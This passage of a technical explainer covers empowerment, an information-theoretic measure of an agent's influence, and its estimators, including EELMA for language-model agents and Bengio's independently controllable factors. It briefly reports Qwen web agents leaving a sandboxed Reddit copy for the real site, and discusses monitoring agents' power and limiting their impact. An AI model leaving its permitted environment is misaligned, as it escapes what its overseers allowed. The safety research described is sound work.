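$$\tfrac12\log_2\big(2\pi e(1+g^2P)\big) - \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e) = \tfrac12\log_2(1+g^2P).$$

This is also the capacity, since no other distribution with the same variance has a higher entropy.

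For several dimensions, a standard technique called singular value decomposition rotates the actions and the readings until $T$ splits into separate modes that do not interact. Each mode has its own gain $g_i$, and the capacity is

$$C = \max_{P_1+P_2+\cdots\,\le\,P}\;\sum_i \tfrac12\log_2(1+g_i^2P_i).$$

(The 2012 paper prints the gain itself in this formula, where the algebra gives its square.) It remains to divide the power among the modes. At the best division, a little extra power must be worth the same in every mode that receives any, or else moving some of it would help. The value of extra power in mode $i$ is proportional to $g_i^2/(1+g_i^2P_i)$. Setting this equal to a common value $1/\mu$ gives

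$$P_i = \mu - \frac{1}{g_i^2},$$

or zero if the result is negative. The method has the name water-filling, because one can picture a tank whose floor has height $1/g_i^2$ under mode $i$. Pouring in an amount $P$ of water brings the surface to the level $\mu$, and the depth above each part of the floor is the power for that mode.

Take two modes with squared gains of 4 and 1, and a power budget of 1. The floor heights are 0.25 and 1. If water covers both, $(\mu - 0.25) + (\mu - 1) = 1$, so $\mu = 1.125$ and the powers are 0.875 and 0.125. The capacity is

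$$\tfrac12\log_2(4.5) + \tfrac12\log_2(1.125) \approx 1.17 \text{ bits}.$$

An equal division would give 1.08 bits. With a budget below 0.75, the weaker mode would get no power at all.

The budget can also change which of two states has the higher empowerment. With a budget of 1, a second state that has two modes with a squared gain of 3 each has higher empowerment than this one (1.32 bits versus 1.17). With a budget of 0.1, the second state has lower empowerment (0.20 bits versus 0.24), because an agent with a small budget depends on its single best mode.

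Salge and colleagues found such a reversal in a simulated pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The pendulum started at the bottom, and the controller always chose the push that led to the highest empowerment half a second later. With a weak motor, the controller swung the pendulum back and forth until it came to rest at the top, although nothing rewarded height. In some settings with a stronger motor, a new ridge of high empowerment appeared around the bottom, and the pendulum stayed there. At every power they tried, the controller could get the pendulum up with some length of time step in the empowerment calculation, so the failures came from the map of empowerment and not from the top being harder to reach.

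Few real systems are linear, but many are nearly linear for small actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026, preprint) computes how a small change in each action would shift the future state of a system that otherwise runs by itself, then applies water-filling to the resulting matrix. This method is fast, but it can miss an option that only a large action would open up, such as jumping over a wall.

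### Guessing the action from the outcome

For a camera image or a page of text, there is usually no such matrix. Another approach relies on a bound that David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003. If someone who sees only the outcome can guess the action, the action must have made a difference to the outcome. Their bound turns the success of the guesses into a number of bits. It starts from the definition of mutual information, written in terms of uncertainty about the action:

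$$I(A;O \mid s) = H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(a \mid o,s)\big].$$

The difficulty lies in $p(a \mid o,s)$, the true probability of each action given the outcome, which Tiomkin and colleagues call the reverse channel. Computing it exactly would again require a list of all the actions and what they lead to. Barber and Agakov replace it with a guess $q(a \mid o,s)$, which can be the output of a neural network. For any outcome,

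$$\sum_a p(a \mid o,s)\log_2\frac{p(a \mid o,s)}{q(a \mid o,s)} \ge 0.$$

The left side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the truth and the guess, and it is zero only when the two agree. Averaging over outcomes shows that $\log_2 q$ is on average no larger than $\log_2 p$, and therefore

$$I(A;O \mid s) \ge H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a \mid o,s)\big].$$

The two sides differ by exactly the average divergence, so training the network to guess better raises the right side towards the true value. The experimenter can calculate the right side without knowing the true reverse channel, because they know the probability with which each action was chosen and can check each guess against the action the agent took.

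The faulty pair of buttons, which lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, transmits 0.531 bits when the person presses each button equally often. A network that predicts the button from the lamp recovers all 0.531 bits if it assigns the matching button a probability of 0.9. The estimate falls to 0.20 bits if the network is underconfident and assigns 0.6, and to 0.32 bits if it is overconfident and assigns 0.99. Enough overconfidence would make the estimate negative, although true mutual information is never negative.

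Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used the bound to estimate empowerment with neural networks. Since empowerment is a capacity, the action probabilities need improving as well as the guesses. For a fixed guesser, the best choice is

$$p(a \mid s) \propto 2^{\,\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(a \mid o,s)]},$$

where the average is over the outcomes of $a$. This favours actions that leave recognisable traces. With a perfect guesser, it is the Blahut-Arimoto update. An estimate of this kind can fall short of the true empowerment because the guesses are poor, or because the action probabilities are.

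### Skills in place of actions

Over a long horizon, most random action sequences achieve very little, and a network has to examine a great many of them to find the few that go somewhere. Skill discovery instead trains a set of behaviours so that an observer can tell from the outcome which one was run. Each behaviour has a label $z$, and the policy $\pi(a \mid s,z)$ chooses actions according to the label as well as the current state. Putting the label in place of the action gives the same bound:

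$$I(Z;O \mid s) \ge H(Z \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(z \mid o,s)\big].$$

During training, the agent draws a label, acts on it and receives an intrinsic reward of $\log_2 q(z \mid o,s) - \log_2 p(z \mid s)$. If there are four equally likely labels and the observer assigns the right one a probability of 0.5, the reward is $\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ bit. When two behaviours have the same result, the observer cannot reliably infer the label from it, which lowers the reward, so training favours behaviours with different results. Unlike a fixed sequence of actions, a behaviour can also react to what happens along the way.

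Variational Intrinsic Control, by Karol Gregor, Danilo Jimenez Rezende and Daan Wierstra, established this approach. According to the preprint *Learning to Accumulate Knowledge with Mutual Information* (2026), DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") uses the states visited along the way as the outcome. DADS (Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills) reverses the guess by using a network to predict the next state from the current state and the label. Skills score well if they are predictable and lead to different places. Measuring how much those places differ requires an estimate of how varied the next states are overall, and an error in that estimate can push the score above the true information.

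Many methods fix the label probabilities, usually making all $K$ labels equally likely. The term $H(Z \mid s)$ is then a constant, $\log_2 K$, and only the behaviours can improve. The agent practises every label, whereas an agent that also learned the label probabilities might settle early on a few skills that were already easy to recognise. However, fixing the probabilities can make the estimate too low. In the room with two working buttons, three equally likely labels give at most 0.918 bits, because two of them have to share a button. An agent that could drop the third label would reach the capacity of 1 bit. The score also cannot exceed $\log_2 K$, even if there are more than $K$ distinct outcomes.

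Skills can reach this ceiling too easily. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) note in their preprint *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* that, without noise, fifty robot paths a millimetre apart score the same as fifty paths to different rooms. They add a little random noise to every action, so that neighbouring paths overlap and the score depends on how far apart the skills end up.

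### Contrastive estimates and the logarithmic limit

Guessing an action is impractical when the action is itself a sentence, since the network would have to spread its probability over every possible sentence. A contrastive estimate turns the problem into a multiple-choice test. It takes $N$ recorded pairs of actions and outcomes, and a network gives every combination a score $f(a,o)$ for how well the two match. For each action $a_i$, the network must then pick out the true outcome $o_i$ from the $N$ outcomes in the batch. The probability it gives to the right one is

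$$r_i = \frac{e^{f(a_i,o_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f(a_i,o_j)}}.$$

The mutual information is at least the average of $\log_2(N r_i)$. This bound is called InfoNCE, and Contrastive Predictive Coding, a 2018 method for learning representations, made it popular. The bound is 0 bits for a network that picks at random ($r_i = 1/N$) and $\log_2 N$ bits for one that is always right and certain ($r_i = 1$).

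A probability cannot exceed 1, so a contrastive estimate of this kind cannot exceed $\log_2 N$. With 256 pairs, the limit is 8 bits. The agent on the open grid that could sense its own past actions had an empowerment of 11.61 bits. Measuring that this way would take at least 3,125 pairs in each test, and each additional bit would double the number.

The limit also applies beyond multiple-choice tests. David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee with high confidence a lower bound that grows faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. For example, suppose an agent produces 256 outcomes, all different. This would happen about 60% of the time in a world with 65,536 equally likely outcomes, and almost always in a world with billions. We cannot rule out the smaller world from this record, so we cannot guarantee more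 than about 16 bits.

Some estimators have no built-in upper limit, but they are less reliable. One of them, based on the Donsker-Varadhan bound, is notorious for estimates that vary wildly from sample to sample. When Garg and colleagues tried it on simulated robots, its values were virtually unbounded.

A high estimate is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. If a valid lower bound is 5 bits on fresh data, the actions carry about 5 bits of information or more, apart from sampling error. An estimate of half a bit may mean that the agent has little influence, but it may also mean that the network is badly trained, the batch is too small or the action probabilities are poorly chosen, so it does not show that the agent is powerless. Estimates also cannot show which of two agents has more influence when both score close to the ceiling.

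### Measuring the influence of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a description of its situation and writes its next action in words. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduced EELMA, a contrastive estimator for such agents. The work began in MATS, an AI alignment research programme. According to the MATS project page, *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, the original aim was to measure how much power these agents have.

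An action is one piece of text, such as an instruction to move left or click a link. The state is the underlying situation, for example the positions of some boxes. Song and colleagues pick a random later moment, usually a few steps ahead, and call the state at that moment $s_*$. Their measure is the average

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[I(a_t;\,s_* \mid s_t)\big].$$

The measure uses the action probabilities of the agent's own policy instead of maximising over possible action probabilities, so it captures the influence the agent exercises, not everything it could do. Song and colleagues call this effective empowerment, while *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a preprint, calls the single-step version on-policy empowerment. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state scores 0 bits, like the person who presses only red.

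In practice, the actions vary because each run has a different goal. The estimator does not use the goals, but they can still affect the result. An agent's goal shapes both its current and later actions, so the current action may predict the final state partly by revealing the goal. This is the same problem as with the hidden timer. The influence may still be the agent's, but the measure can attribute it to the wrong action.

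EELMA uses a pretrained text encoder to turn each description and action into a short list of numbers. It then trains two contrastive scores, one that predicts the later observation from the current observation and action, and another that predicts it from the current observation alone. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. With a batch size of 256, neither contrastive objective can exceed 8 bits. Each objective is a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low, and so can an EELMA score.

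Song and colleagues tested EELMA on two text games small enough for empowerment to be calculated directly: a 5-by-5 grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four disks, which has 81 configurations. The estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct calculation (1 would mean identical order). When another language model reworded the descriptions in varied English, EELMA's estimates for the grid stayed close, with a mean of 0.155 bits against a true 0.134. For the Tower of Hanoi, the main results also show small errors, but an appendix gives a mean of 0.025 bits against a true 0.295. Simply asking a language model to rate the empowerment of each state produced figures 10 to 25 times too high.

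In both games, agents with higher scores tended to earn more reward. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The comparisons covered GPT and Claude models and the open model families Gemma, Qwen and Llama, all released in 2025 or earlier.

The harder test was WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B as agents. Empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with discounted reward on three of the four sites, but no clear relationship with it on the shopping site, where Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning about prices was the bottleneck. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. This was higher than for simpler measures of varied behaviour, whose correlations were 0.16 at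 most, but a correlation across 16 points needs to be about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level.

Discounted reward also penalises slow agents, so it can give a different ranking from plain success. The figures for the copy of Reddit show how much this matters:

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
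| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |

The model that completed the most tasks has the lowest empowerment of the three. Qwen also distorted the comparison because in 43 of its 106 runs on this site, it left the test copy for outside addresses, often the real Reddit. This gave it many different outcomes and a fairly high score but did not help it complete its tasks.

A similar failure occurred in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with software tools. For airline tasks, empowerment rose with the size of the Qwen model, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. For retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3 to 7% of the time, empowerment fell as model size increased. The smaller models invented various invalid commands, each with its own error message, and EELMA counted the messages as different outcomes.

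Song and colleagues also looked for single actions that greatly expand what an agent can do. In a version of the shopping administration site without automatic login, GPT-4o had to find a username and password on another page, and succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.154 bits for typing a valid password and −0.112 bits for typing an invalid one, a negative value that can only be estimation error. The difference between valid and invalid entries was statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames. EELMA was not given labels marking logins as important, so a monitor might use it to flag such actions, though error messages would still cause false alarms.

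Later work has returned to what an agent could do rather than what it usually does. Garg and colleagues estimate the best achievable information between 50 skills and later states, using only recordings of earlier behaviour. They train a network to predict where each skill would lead, and adjust the skills to make those destinations easier to tell apart. For a simulated four-legged robot, estimated empowerment was highest next to a ball it could kick, and in a maze it was highest at the junctions. It collapsed at the entrances to teleporters that sent the agent to a random place. Garg and colleagues compared their method with existing estimators, including a version of EELMA adapted to continuous movements. A contrastive estimator captured the broad pattern but was quite noisy, while one based on DADS gave its maximum value almost everywhere. Nobody can calculate the true empowerment in these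 environments, so Garg and colleagues judged the maps of estimated empowerment by whether they looked right.

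## Independently controllable factors: the proposal of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues

An agent with 2 bits of empowerment might control one dial with four positions, or two switches that it can set separately. Both cases get the same score. Bengio and colleagues looked for a way to find such separate controls from experience. They hypothesized that some of the factors behind an agent's observations are aspects of the world that the agent can change one at a time. If so, the agent can discover those factors by trying actions and tracking what changes together and what changes alone.

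A factor is independently controllable if some policy can change it without changing the other factors. The position of a cup on a table is such a factor if someone can slide the cup without disturbing the plates. The weather outside the window also affects what a camera in the room records, but it is not independently controllable because nobody in the room can change it. Bengio and colleagues admit that the assumption is strong. They treat it as a preference that narrows down the many possible solutions to a learning problem, not as a law about the world.

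The group developed the idea over three papers, each with Yoshua Bengio as last author. The first, led by Emmanuel Bengio in March 2017, pairs each feature with its own policy. In August 2017, Valentin Thomas, Jules Pondard, Emmanuel Bengio and six others wrote *Independently Controllable Factors*, in which a network can generate factors to suit the scene. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues, 2018) then connected the method with mutual information.

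### One policy for each feature

The starting point is an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder $f$ turns an observation $s$, such as an image, into $n$ features $f_1(s),\ldots,f_n(s)$, and the decoder $g$ tries to rebuild the image from them. Training reduces the reconstruction error

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert s - g(f(s))\rVert^2,$$

which is half the squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. There are far fewer features than pixels, so the encoder has to keep whatever distinguishes one image from another.

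Low reconstruction error alone does not give each feature a meaning. If the only thing that changes in a picture is the position of a square on a grid, one encoder might output the coordinates $x$ and $y$, and another $x+y$ and $x-y$. The decoder can recover the exact position from either pair, so the reconstruction error is equally low. The same is true of any other reversible scrambling of the features, because the decoder can learn to undo it.

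To choose between such encoders, Bengio and colleagues train $n$ policies along with the $n$ features. The job of policy $\pi_k$ is to change feature $f_k$ and nothing else. Suppose that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and let $\Delta_k$ be the size of the resulting change in feature $k$, whether up or down. Selectivity is the average share of that change in the total change of all $n$ features:

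$$\mathrm{sel}(s,a,k) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\frac{\Delta_k}{\Delta_1+\cdots+\Delta_n}\right], \qquad \Delta_k = |f_k(s')-f_k(s)|.$$

If an action changes three features by 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the total is 1 and the selectivity for the first feature is 0.9. If it changes two features equally and no others, the selectivity for each is 0.5. The selectivities for one action and one outcome always add up to 1, so an action can be fully selective for at most one feature.

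Moving the square one cell to the right changes $x$ by 1 and leaves $y$ unchanged, so the encoder that outputs coordinates has a selectivity of 1. The same move changes both $x+y$ and $x-y$ by 1, so the scrambled encoder has a selectivity of only 0.5. Which encoder scores higher depends on the agent as well as the grid. An agent that could move only diagonally would change either $x+y$ or $x-y$ at each step but never both, so the scrambled encoder would score higher.

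Because selectivity is a ratio, changes of 0.009, 0.001 and 0 also give 0.9. The encoder therefore can't raise its score by scaling up the features, but selectivity also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Selectivity is undefined for an action that changes nothing, since the ratio is then zero divided by zero.

The full loss combines the two aims:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\tfrac12\lVert s-g(f(s))\rVert^2\right] \;-\; \lambda\sum_k \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\log \mathrm{sel}(s,a,k)\right].$$

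Training minimises this quantity. The first term is the average reconstruction error. The second rewards each policy for choosing actions that are selective for its own feature, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this reward. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a single feature, raising selectivity from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss by about 0.06, which outweighs any smaller increase in reconstruction error. The logarithm of selectivity is −0.11 at a selectivity of 0.9, −0.69 at 0.5 and −2.30 at 0.1, so it penalises very unselective actions heavily. In August the group used plain selectivity in the loss and listed the logarithm among several variants that might be easier to train.

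In each round of training, the algorithm samples an observation and adjusts the encoder and decoder to reconstruct it more accurately. Then, for each feature $k$, it adjusts the encoder so that the actions favoured by $\pi_k$ change that feature more selectively, and adjusts $\pi_k$ to favour the most selective actions. The features and policies are therefore learned together. No feature is assigned a meaning in advance, and feature 3, for example, can come to represent a horizontal position only if policy 3 learns to move something sideways.

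### A square and two digits

In the first test, four actions moved a square of 2 by 2 pixels up, down, left and right on a grid of 12 by 12. The network had four features. Bengio and colleagues used a directed version of selectivity, which drops the absolute value in the numerator so that a policy has to increase its feature, not just change it. Two features came to track the square's vertical position and the other two its horizontal position, and each policy learned one of the four directions. A plain autoencoder also reconstructed the images correctly, but its features did not align with the coordinates.

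The scores in this test cannot all be high. When the square moves up, the feature that rises with upward movement increases, and its partner, which rises with downward movement, decreases. The denominator includes both changes, so the directed scores of the two partners average 0.5 at best. A selectivity of 0.5 may therefore indicate two tangled factors in one set-up and the intended result in another.

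The August experiments included a noisy version of the grid, in which the agent's chosen action sometimes had no effect or was replaced by a random one. The features still recovered the coordinates when this happened half the time, although the group had to train more slowly.

In a second test, Bengio and colleagues gave the agent eight actions: the four ordinary moves, a duplicate of the move down, a diagonal move down and to the right, and two actions that increased or decreased the colour value of the square. Each policy soon concentrated on one action, though the policy for moving down could use either of the two identical actions. Duplicates have equal selectivity, so selectivity gave the algorithm no basis for treating them as separate controls. Empowerment handles duplicates the same way because it counts outcomes instead of actions.

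The August paper contained the most demanding test of selectivity itself. The group placed two handwritten digits on a grid, one always odd and the other always even so that the network could tell them apart. The agent could move each digit in four directions, giving it eight actions in total. The four true features were the horizontal and vertical positions of each digit. The encoder saw only pixels and this time trained on selectivity alone, with no reconstruction term. Each true feature had an almost linear relationship with at least one learned feature.

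Training took longer than it did with an autoencoder, but the result rules out the possible objection that the reconstruction term was mainly responsible for the earlier results. The environment was still very simple. The agent controlled everything that varied, and every action moved one digit along one axis. The evidence consists of plotted curves, with no numerical comparison against other methods of disentangling.

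### Factors generated for each scene

A fixed list of features works only if every scene contains the same things. For example, feature 3 can stand for the position of a red circle as long as there is always exactly one red circle. If the number and kinds of objects change from scene to scene, feature 3 no longer has a clear meaning. Bengio and colleagues relate this to the binding problem in neuroscience, the question of how a brain keeps track of which properties belong to which object. Separate detectors for red, blue, circles and squares would respond the same way to a red circle beside a blue square as to a red square beside a blue circle.

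The group's answer was to replace the number $k$ with a factor embedding $\phi$, a list of numbers that serves as a name for the factor. A network called the generator produces it from the encoded scene $h = f(s)$ and some random noise $z$:

$$\phi = \Phi(h,z).$$

Different draws of the noise can produce different factors for the same scene. One factor might represent the light in a room with a light switch, and the generator would ideally never produce that factor in a room without a switch. A single policy network takes $\phi$ as an additional input, so each factor has its own policy $\pi_\phi$. The agent draws a factor, follows its policy for one or more steps, and encodes the final scene as $h'$.

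A score $A(h',h,\phi)$ then measures how well the change from $h$ to $h'$ fits the factor. In the 2018 paper's first experiment, Thomas and colleagues interpret $\phi$ directly as the intended change and use a Gaussian curve:

$$A(h',h,\phi) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h'-(h+\phi)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The score is 1 if the change equals $\phi$ exactly and falls towards 0 as the two move apart, at a rate that depends on the width $\sigma$. A good match is not enough, because the same change might fit every other factor just as well. Selectivity therefore compares the score with the average over the factors $\phi'$ that the generator could have produced for that scene:

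$$\mathcal{S}(h,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{h'}\left[\log_2\frac{A(h',h,\phi)}{\mathbb{E}_{\phi'}\left[A(h',h,\phi')\right]}\right].$$

(The August paper has nearly the same ratio without the logarithm. Base 2 gives the result in bits.)

Suppose there are four equally likely factors, for moving up, down, left and right, and each change scores 1 on its own factor and 0 on the others. The average score is then 0.25, the ratio is 4 and the selectivity is 2 bits. If the policy for "down" moved up instead, and its factor changed to match, an upward move would score 1 on two of the four factors. The average would rise to 0.5, and selectivity for those two factors would drop to 1 bit. Training therefore pushes the factors towards changes that differ from one another.

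Averaging over every possible factor is impossible, so Thomas and colleagues draw a batch of 256 or 1,024 factors and let the agent run one of them. Because the batch includes the one the agent ran, the estimate can't exceed 8 bits with 256 factors or 10 bits with 1,024, the same limit as for a contrastive estimate of empowerment.

### From selectivity to mutual information

Average selectivity is also a lower bound on the mutual information between the factor and the outcome. The easiest way to see this is to turn the score into a guess about which factor the agent was following. Let $p(\phi \mid h)$ be the probability of each factor in the starting scene, and define

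$$q(\phi \mid h',h) = \frac{p(\phi \mid h)\,A(h',h,\phi)}{\mathbb{E}_{\phi'}\left[A(h',h,\phi')\right]}.$$

These values are never negative, and they add up to 1 because the denominator is the sum of all the numerators (an integral, if the factors vary continuously). So $q$ is a proper set of probabilities for an observer who sees the start and the end and has to name the factor. Dividing by $p(\phi \mid h)$ and taking logarithms gives

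$$\log_2\frac{q(\phi \mid h',h)}{p(\phi \mid h)} = \log_2\frac{A(h',h,\phi)}{\mathbb{E}_{\phi'}\left[A(h',h,\phi')\right]},$$

and the average of the right side is the average selectivity. The true mutual information has the same form, with the true probability $p(\phi \mid h',h)$ in place of the guess. Barber and Agakov's inequality shows that no guess can do better than the truth on average, and therefore

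$$I(\phi;h' \mid h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(\phi \mid h',h)}{p(\phi \mid h)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{q(\phi \mid h',h)}{p(\phi \mid h)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[\mathcal{S}(h,\phi)\right].$$

Thomas and colleagues derive the same bound from the Donsker-Varadhan formula and write it with a maximum over all the networks' weights. Those weights include the policy's, and a different policy would also change the information on the left side, so it is safest to apply the inequality to one set of weights at a time. If the agent draws each factor independently of the earlier ones, summing the bound over a trajectory gives a lower bound on the directed information from factors to encoded states.

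The bound can be quite loose. For two features, Thomas and colleagues chose a width of $\sigma = \sqrt{2}$. Suppose four factors lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, which is roughly where one version of their generator puts them. A perfectly executed change then scores 1 on its own factor, 0.37 on each of the two neighbouring ones and 0.14 on the opposite one. Selectivity is 1.1 bits, although the four outcomes are completely distinguishable and carry 2 bits.

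Selectivity in this form closely resembles empowerment. Both depend on how many bits of information the outcome contains about the agent's choice of behaviour, and both fall when different behaviours have the same result. The factor has the same role as the label in skill discovery. It is generated from private noise, which rules out the hidden timer problem, where a common cause produced both the action and the outcome. Because the generator and the policies are both trained to increase the bound, the result moves towards a channel capacity.

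Training may stop well short of the best set of behaviours. The outcome in the formula is also the encoded scene $h'$ rather than the scene itself, so selectivity does not measure any effect that the encoder discards.

The larger difference is that the 2018 method can find separate directions of change, but its score, unlike the 2017 ratio, does not favour lining up each direction with a single feature. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible rewriting of the outcomes, so $x$ and $y$ carry exactly as many bits as $x+y$ and $x-y$. An agent could therefore maximise its information and still have a tangled representation. Any disentangling the 2018 method achieves must come from other parts of the design, such as the small number of features and the requirement that a factor resemble the change it causes. Even the Gaussian score is unchanged by some scrambling, because rotating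 the encoded space and the factors together preserves every distance.

An information measure can accomplish a related task by itself. According to *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, agents that maximise empowerment learn representations that ignore features irrelevant to control. Ignoring these features is easier than separating the ones an agent can influence from each other.

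### Redundant moves, combined moves and longer policies

The group tested generated factors in MazeBase, a collection of ten small two-dimensional games, using the games' environments but not their tasks. The agent is a red circle in an image of 64 by 64 pixels and can move anywhere except onto orange blocks. To make the problem harder, the group added two actions to the usual four: a second copy of "up" and a combined move down and to the left. Policies lasted one step, and the encoder had only two features, which made the result easy to plot.

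After training with both selectivity and reconstruction, the group sampled 1,000 changes in the encoded scene. These changes fell into four main clusters, one for each direction. Both copies of "up" belonged to the same cluster. The combined move had no sizeable cluster, according to the group because "down" and "left" already account for it. The horizontal and vertical directions were at right angles in the encoded space, so one could read the agent's position directly from the two features. The resulting map had a gap where a block occupied a cell.

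From an open cell, the six actions lead to five different places, so empowerment is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, whereas four equally likely directions carry only 2 bits. Adding a factor for the combined move would therefore have raised the mutual information, so the bound is not the reason that factor is missing. The group's explanation is plausible, since a list of separate controls should leave out combinations. But the plot would look much the same if the generator had failed to cover that action, a fault that did appear in the group's harder tests.

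Once each action corresponds to a fixed change in the features, one can predict the result of several moves by adding up their changes and passing the total through the decoder. One can also work backwards from the difference between a starting scene and a goal to find the moves that would produce it, though not their order. *Independently Controllable Factors* gives examples of both but warns that neither will work in general. The method captures only what the agent directly controls, so the predictions leave out other agents and anything that moves by itself.

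For the next experiment, Thomas and colleagues extended the policies to three steps. They changed the score to $\max\{0, \langle h'-h,\phi\rangle\}$, which is high when the change points in the same direction as the factor and zero when it points the opposite way. Another network, $T$, learned to predict the encoded scene three steps later from the current scene and the factor, by reducing the error

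$$\lVert h_{t+3} - T(h_t,\phi)\rVert^2.$$

The network never trained on predicted pixels. In the example that Thomas and colleagues show, the decoder still turned the network's prediction for the policy the agent followed into an image that matched the actual final scene. With other factors, the network predicted other outcomes, which suggests that the factors covered several kinds of change.

In another example, the agent acted in a 4 by 4 grid with switches. Following one factor, it moved down two cells and began to toggle a switch repeatedly. At the fourth step, a random exploratory action moved it up and off the switch, and the policy moved it back down to resume toggling. Here the factor represents a behaviour that can correct its course, unlike an open-loop sequence of actions.

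The switch example also shows that which factors count as independently controllable depends on the horizon, as empowerment does. The agent has to change its own position to reach the switch. It can leave everything else as it was by walking back after toggling, but two steps there, one toggle and two steps back make five steps. The switch is therefore independently controllable from that starting point with policies of five steps, but not with policies of three.

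### Collapse, instability and strict independence

Thomas and colleagues report that the generator often suffered from mode collapse, meaning it kept producing a few kinds of factor and neglected the rest. They saw this consistently in the experiment with switches, and also with the three-step policies. It is a serious fault in a method for listing what an agent can control, because when a factor is missing, we can't tell whether the agent lacks that ability or the generator failed to produce the factor.

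Policies also tended to settle on a single action too early, even though the training objective included a term that favours varied actions. Once a policy stops trying alternatives, training cannot reveal that one of them was more selective. When the group joined the networks' two inputs, the noise and the scene, end to end, the networks tended to ignore one of them. Multiplying every number in one input by every number in the other worked better. With so many parts to tune, Thomas and colleagues describe the learning algorithm as unstable and say that they need to understand both the optimisation and the objective better.

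They also suspect that the independence requirement, which they regard as the method's strength, is too strict and "should maybe be relaxed". Many ordinary abilities don't meet it. For example, a person can't carry a full cup of coffee without moving the coffee too. If one feature represents the cup's position and another the coffee's, each gets a selectivity of 0.5, even though the person can clearly control the cup. The encoder could merge the two features into one, but then no feature would represent the coffee separately when the person pours it out.

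The group says that embeddings are an attempt to handle scenes with varying sets of objects, and that a fundamental problem of representation remains. Research has continued with other training objectives. In *From Pixels to Factors*, for instance, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2026) recover the known controllable factors of several small games from pixels.

### A list of controls as a measure of influence

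The Montreal group wanted better representations, and a measure of influence is a by-product. Their method produces a list of things the agent can change, each with a policy for changing it. The list can therefore show, for example, whether an agent can operate a particular switch and how, which a number of bits cannot. The generator takes the current scene into account, so the list can also differ from place to place, as empowerment does.

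The list doesn't give a total for the agent's influence. In the 2017 version, the designer sets the number of features before training. Counting the entries of a generated list would be little better, because a lamp switch and a power station switch would each count as one. Selectivity doesn't distinguish them either, since it ignores the size of a change. It gives low scores even to very large effects if they are spread across many features. A person who could do nothing but open a dam might alter a thousand features of the valley below by equal amounts, and the selectivity for each would be 0.001.

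*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a similar weakness in empowerment. It considers penalising an agent for its empowerment, so that the agent would avoid positions from which it could have a large impact. The paper concludes that this would not quite work, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings more than how much it affects them. An agent would have maximal empowerment if a bystander wrote down everything it did, even if its actions had no other effect.

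Yoshua Bengio's proposal comes up in the discussion under *Learning Impact in RL*, an online post by an author identified only as David. The post suggests training one part of a model to predict what the world would do by itself and another to capture the agent's impact, which a designer could then limit. In the discussion, David mentions a talk in which Bengio described causal disentangling. He groups causal disentangling with empowerment as a way to direct an agent's learning towards maximal influence, which he thinks would be a bad goal for an agent. He suggests instead that the agent learn as much as possible about its potential impact while a competing objective keeps its actual impact small.

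David calls this a tentative idea, and he doubts any scheme that depends on a learned representation. Such a representation may miss unobserved or long-term effects, including those of other agents that the first agent creates, and he sees no practical way to verify that it is good enough. The participants also discussed how an agent could predict its potential impact without trying dangerous actions, and one reply was that humans do this with a predictive model of the world. The Montreal group's algorithms learn an action's selectivity from what happens when the agent takes it, so they would need such a model to do the same.

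## What acting on the world can and cannot reveal about its causes

The Montreal group could check its features against coordinates it had programmed itself. Outside such tests, nobody has a list of the true factors, so we need another reason to trust the features a system learns. The usual standard is identifiability, which means that the data determine the factors, up to harmless changes such as a different order or different units.

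### Why watching is not enough

Independent component analysis is the classical method for recovering factors from passive data. It assumes that the factors are statistically independent and looks for features that are independent too. This works for linear mixtures, such as several voices adding up at several microphones, as long as the factors are not Gaussian. It fails if the mixture can be any reversible nonlinear function, because infinitely many sets of features are then statistically independent, as Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) explains that independence alone is too weak a constraint to recover the factors.

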